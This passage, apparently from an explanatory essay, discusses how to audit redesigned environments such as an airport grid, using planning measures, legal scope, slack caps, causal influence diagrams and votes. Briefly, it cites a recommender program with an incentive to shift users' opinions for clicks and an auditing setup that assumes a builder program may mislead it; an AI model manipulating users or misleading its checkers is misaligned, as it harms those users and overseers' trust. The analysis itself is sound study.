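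Most of the redesigns in the planning literature fall outside both provisions. An airport hall is not an online interface, so Article 25 doesn't apply to the barrier or the route past the shops. Even if the airport used AI to choose the layout, a visible wall that adds a few steps is unlikely to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision or cause significant harm. Neither provision covers the evacuation layout, for the same reasons. A shop's own website usually isn't a platform, because it doesn't publish content on behalf of its users, though consumer law still applies.

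The decoy falls outside Article 5 because it distorts a robot's behaviour, not a person's. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may not apply to the guard tower at all. The showroom is harder to classify. If an AI system controls the doors, it deliberately deceives a person into entering a room he would otherwise have avoided, so whether Article 5 applies may depend on whether being caught counts as significant harm.

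The police barrier probably falls outside both. It isn't online, it deceives nobody, and it doesn't impair party members' ability to decide where to go. The police might also claim the national security exemption. Human rights or data protection law could still apply, but the objection would be to the surveillance, not to the barrier's influence on anyone's route.

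## How could a redesign be audited?

The law doesn't restrict most redesigns, so anyone who wants to check one needs another method. There seems to be no published standard for auditing how a redesigned environment influences the agents in it, and no published case of such an audit. The closest is IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, which would require organisations to produce specific records as evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. IEEE, an engineering association, approved the project in June 2017 and still lists it as a draft. The standard would cover systems that adapt how they influence people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a fixed wall.

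A *sludge audit* looks for unjustified obstacles that make an everyday service hard to use. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) draws principles of good practice from ten case studies. These came from a project in which, according to the OECD, 16 governments from 14 countries audited their own services. In *Dark patterns and sludge audits* (2023), Mills, Whittle and colleagues tested 14 large online services, including Facebook and Amazon, against what they call the "equal clicks principle", that leaving a service should be as easy as joining it. Many of the services failed.

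Atzori (2025) argues in *Measuring Administrative Friction* that existing models for sludge audits are vague and hard to put into practice. The measures from planning research are much more exact, but an auditor needs a full model of the environment to compute them.

### Six steps

An audit based on those measures could go as follows:

1. Record the earlier environment: the states, the actions and their costs, the starting point, the possible goals, and what the observer could see.
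2. List every change, including new signs and sensors.
3. For each goal, work out whether the agent can still reach it, what the cheapest plan costs, and how many optimal plans are left.
4. Recompute worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), and the agent's distance from any place where its presence earns the designer money.
5. Get the designer to state the purpose of the redesign precisely enough to score it.
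6. Undo each change in turn. If the score stays the same, the stated purpose doesn't need that change.

In the last step, the auditor should also try undoing changes in groups. If two barriers do the same job, each looks unnecessary while the other is in place.

The auditor should check the designer's list of changes rather than trust it. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one AI program builds software environments for other programs to work in, and a second program audits them, with instructions to assume that the builder is misleading it and to rely on evidence such as log files and database states. That audit is about quality, not influence, but the same rule makes sense for a building, where an auditor can walk through the hall and compare it with the old floor plan.

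### The audit on the grid

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to six layouts of the airport grid. The "shop" layout closes two upward moves on the left to keep an agent bound for G1 close to G2. The "privacy" layout closes those two moves and their mirror images on the right. In the last two layouts, an agent can enter the top row only at one of the goals. The "hidden" column gives the number of opening moves that never reveal the goal, and the last column gives the average distance to G2 for an agent bound for G1.

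| Layout | Moves removed | Steps to G1 / G2 | Optimal plans for G1 / G2 | wcd | Hidden | Distance to G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 / 6 | 15 / 15 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| One barrier | 1 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.55 |
| Shop | 2 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 15 | 4 | 0 | 3.86 |
| Privacy | 4 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.86 |
| Way in at G1 only | 4 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 6 | 6 | 7.23 |
| Way in at G2 only | 4 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.06 |

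Suppose the airport puts up the single barrier and says it wants to recognise passengers' destinations early. Both gates are as close as before, so the layout passes Keren and colleagues' cost test. The barrier also does what the airport says, and taking it down would raise wcd from 0 back to 4. But it removes two thirds of the optimal plans, which an auditor who checked only journey lengths would miss.

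The airport could have exposed destinations just as early while leaving passengers more choice. If it closed the left turns out of the middle column at (2,1), (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4), anyone who started by going up would have to be heading for G2. Passengers bound for G1 would still have five shortest routes, but those bound for G2 would keep all fifteen. A search that breaks ties by the number of changes would choose the barrier because it takes one change instead of four. The smallest redesign isn't necessarily the least restrictive, so an auditor should ask which one the designer was looking for.

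Now suppose the airport builds the privacy layout and says it wants to protect passengers from being tracked to their gates. The layout passes step 6 because every change is needed for that purpose. If the auditor reopens the upward move from (0,3), for example, passengers bound for G1 get ten more shortest routes, all revealing their goal by the fourth move. Reopening any of the other three blocked moves also lowers the score from 4 to 0.

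Pozanco and colleagues present the shop and privacy layouts as solutions to separate problems, and they score the privacy layout only for privacy. But applying their distance formula to the privacy layout gives about 3.86, the same score as the shop layout, because both layouts leave a passenger bound for G1 the same single route. That route comes within two moves of G2, so the privacy layout would also benefit a shop owner there.

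The layout alone, including the number of changes, doesn't reveal the airport's motive. The shop owner needs only the two closures on the left, so the two on the right could be a sign that the airport cares about privacy. But if there is a shop at each gate, all four closures are good for business, since passengers bound for G2 now come just as close to G1. An airport that cared only about the shop at G2 could also have added the two closures on the right as cover. An auditor who wants to know the motive will have to look at leases, emails and the minutes of meetings.

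### Asking for the rejected alternatives

An auditor can learn more from the redesigns the designer rejected. The search by Pozanco and colleagues found an average of 14.35 equally good redesigns per problem it improved, and as many as 960. They consider this useful because people like to have several solutions to choose from. But when several redesigns serve the stated purpose equally well, that purpose can't explain why the designer chose one over the others.

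The last two layouts in the table show how much can depend on that choice. Both hide the goal for six moves and take four removals, so they are tied as privacy designs. The first sends everyone bound for G2 past G1, and the second sends everyone bound for G1 past G2. For passengers bound for G1, the average distance to G2 is 7.23 in the first layout and 3.06 in the second. An auditor shown only the second layout, with the way in at G2, would see a strong privacy design with an unfortunate detour, but one shown both would want to know why the airport chose the layout that takes people through its shop.

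An auditor's suspicion should depend on how likely the designer was to pick the most profitable layout by chance. If 14 layouts tie, that chance is 1 in 14, so picking the most profitable one is only weak evidence that profit guided the choice. With 960 tied layouts, the chance is about 0.1%. If the same company redesigned three halls, each with 14 tied layouts, the chance of randomly picking the most profitable one every time is 1 in 2,744.

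These figures assume that an innocent designer would choose at random, but a real one probably wouldn't. It might take the layout that is cheapest to build, or the first one the program printed. The auditor should therefore ask for the designer's reason and check whether that reason singles out the chosen layout.

The list of alternatives is only as good as the search that produced it. A designer who didn't like the first results could have adjusted the score, the suboptimality bound, the permitted changes or the time limit until the desired layout appeared, so the auditor needs all four and should run the search again.

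For some problems, only one design meets the requirements, so an auditor has nothing to compare it with. If both journeys on the grid have to stay at six moves, the privacy layout is the only one with four removals that hides the goal for four moves. An airport that chose this layout to benefit the shop would show the same list of alternatives as one that chose it for privacy.

### Capping the agent's loss

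A cap limits the damage whatever the motive is. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, study a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way, because nobody told it that rugs matter. The user rearranges the room to prevent this. The robot's *slack* is the most it may lose as a result:

best expected result in the original room − expected result in the new room ≤ slack.

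The user tests each change and puts the room back if the robot can no longer finish its task within the slack. Every trial starts from the original room, so small losses can't build up across trials. In a simulated driving task, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein varied the slack from 0 to 25% of the car's best result. With less slack, the designer could prevent fewer of the side effects.

On the grid, a slack of 25% allows one and a half extra moves. That rules out both layouts with a single way in, which add four moves. But the single barrier and the privacy layout pass even with no slack, because they don't lengthen either journey. To protect the choice of route, the auditor needs a separate limit, such as a rule that at least a third of the optimal plans for each goal must survive. The barrier would narrowly pass that rule, and the privacy layout would fail it.

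The cap also has to apply to each agent separately, as it does when Saisubramanian and Zilberstein extend their method to many robots or cars. Suppose one passenger in ten is bound for G1 and the airport makes everyone enter the top row at G2. The passengers bound for G1 then walk two thirds further, but the average journey gets only 0.4 moves longer. That is an increase of less than 7%, which would pass a 25% cap on the average.

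Some changes solve the problem without affecting the agent's behaviour. For example, if the designer covers the rug with a protective sheet, the robot can carry on as before. When a change like this is available, an auditor can reasonably ask why the designer chose one that redirects the agent. However, a change that leaves behaviour unaffected can still be harmful, as with a hidden camera.

### What does the designer stand to gain?

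An auditor who doesn't know what the designer intends can still work out what would benefit the designer. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with nodes for the decision, whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximise (the utility), and other variables, and arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a program recommends posts to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

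The general rule is that a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, and only if, one can follow the arrows from the decision through that variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues developed the rule to analyse AI systems, but an auditor can also treat an airport as the decision-maker. If the shop's rent depends on its sales, the path is

layout → passengers' routes → shop sales → rent → airport's income,

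and the airport may have an incentive to steer passengers. If the rent is fixed, the arrow from sales to rent disappears and so does the incentive, at least until the lease comes up for renewal.

If a security firm designs the hall and is paid for each passenger destination it guesses correctly, it can earn more by making passengers more predictable, even if it gets no better at observing them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar problem with a program that answers questions and is rewarded for being right. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. One remedy is to choose at random whether people read the answer or the program can earn a reward for it, never both. An airport could apply the same idea by paying the firm for accuracy only in halls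 that somebody else designed.

The 2019 analysis also counted incentives to change things the decision-maker would like to change but can't. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. The 2021 rule avoids this by requiring a path that starts at the decision.

A diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so an extra pound of rent and an extra million look the same. It also leaves out side effects. An airport with a fixed rent has no incentive to send people past the shop, yet the privacy layout sends them there anyway. The auditor also has to know the causal structure, which is hardest to find out in the cases that matter most, such as a secret payment from the shop to the architect.

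### Trials and votes

The table assumes that passengers take the shortest routes. A randomised field trial, like the one suggested earlier for the barrier, would show what they actually do. For the privacy layout, the airport could run the full layout and four variants, each with a different closed passage open, on randomly chosen days. The auditor would then learn whether each closure improves privacy for real passengers, and could check the shop's takings on the same days. A rise in takings wouldn't show that the airport had wanted it, but it would measure the benefit, which the airport would have to disclose.

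Another approach is to let the people affected choose the objective. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a framework for this, *Social Environment Design*. In each round, the participants vote on what the designer should aim for, the designer changes the rules to pursue that aim, and everyone acts under the new rules until the next vote. The framework can limit how far the designer may change the rules. In an example about picking apples, the votes set the balance between the total harvest and the harvest of the worst-off player, and the designer then sets three tax rates. The proposal comes with code but no experimental results.

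The designer's own preferences can also count in the vote. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues include them so that the framework can cover cases like an auction, where the seller may only want revenue. An auditor would need to check how much weight the designer's preferences get, because the vote is not a safeguard if the airport's preferences alone decide it.

A fair vote can still produce a layout that is unfair to the minority. Suppose 90 of 100 passengers are bound for G2 and the majority votes for as much privacy as possible. Making everyone enter the top row at G2 adds no moves for that majority but adds four for each of the other ten passengers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list how to respect minority views as an open problem. A cap on each passenger's loss would solve it here, so the vote and the cap work better together. The vote also doesn't settle which of several tied layouts to build,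 so the auditor would still need to see the alternatives.

### What an audit can miss

An audit's result depends on which layout it uses as the baseline. Suppose the airport closes the passages into the top row one a year, starting from the left, until only the one at G2 is open. The journey to G1 takes 6 moves after the first year, 6 after the second, 8 after the third and 10 after the fourth. If each audit compares the hall with the year before, a cap of two extra moves never blocks a closure, even though the journey becomes four moves longer overall. The auditor should keep a record of the oldest layout and compare each later one with it.

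A new building has no earlier layout to compare it with, but an auditor could use the equal clicks principle, which compares two journeys through the same environment. The auditor could ask why one gate is 10 moves from the entrance when the other is 6. There may be a good reason, as there may be when a bank makes closing an account harder than opening one. Mills and colleagues say the principle doesn't suit every case and treat it as a rule of thumb.

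The auditor's model of the agent may also be wrong. With the single barrier, wcd is 0 for passengers who take shortest routes and 6 for those willing to walk two extra steps. An auditor should repeat the calculation with several suboptimality bounds, and preferably with records of how people have moved through the hall, because using the designer's own model would reproduce any mistakes in it. Similarly, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein say that the guarantee behind the slack doesn't hold if the agent's planning problem is solved only approximately, with no bound on the error.

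An auditor has to find out what data the observer receives, which may mean inspecting its computers as well as the building, because sensors are easier to hide than walls. If the airport builds the privacy layout and then installs a scanner at the entrance that reads boarding passes, it knows every passenger's gate before they start walking. The number of routes, their lengths and the distances to the shop would stay the same in the table. Only the two columns about recognition would change, and only if the auditor knew about the scanner.

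An environment that differs from person to person is harder still to audit. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, a call for contributors to the draft standard on nudging, points out that systems may choose which individuals to nudge, tailor their methods to each one and learn from the results. A website can do this with every page it displays. If 2% of visitors get a different layout at random, an auditor who makes 50 test visits has a 36% chance of never seeing it. With 150 visits, the chance is about 5%. But if the website selects people who are elderly or in debt, an auditor testing from the office may never see the layout, however many visits they make.

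In these cases, the auditor has to examine the rule that decides who sees what and a log of the layouts people actually got. The auditor can then apply the six steps to each version separately and compare the groups who received them. Causal influence diagrams are less helpful here because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.
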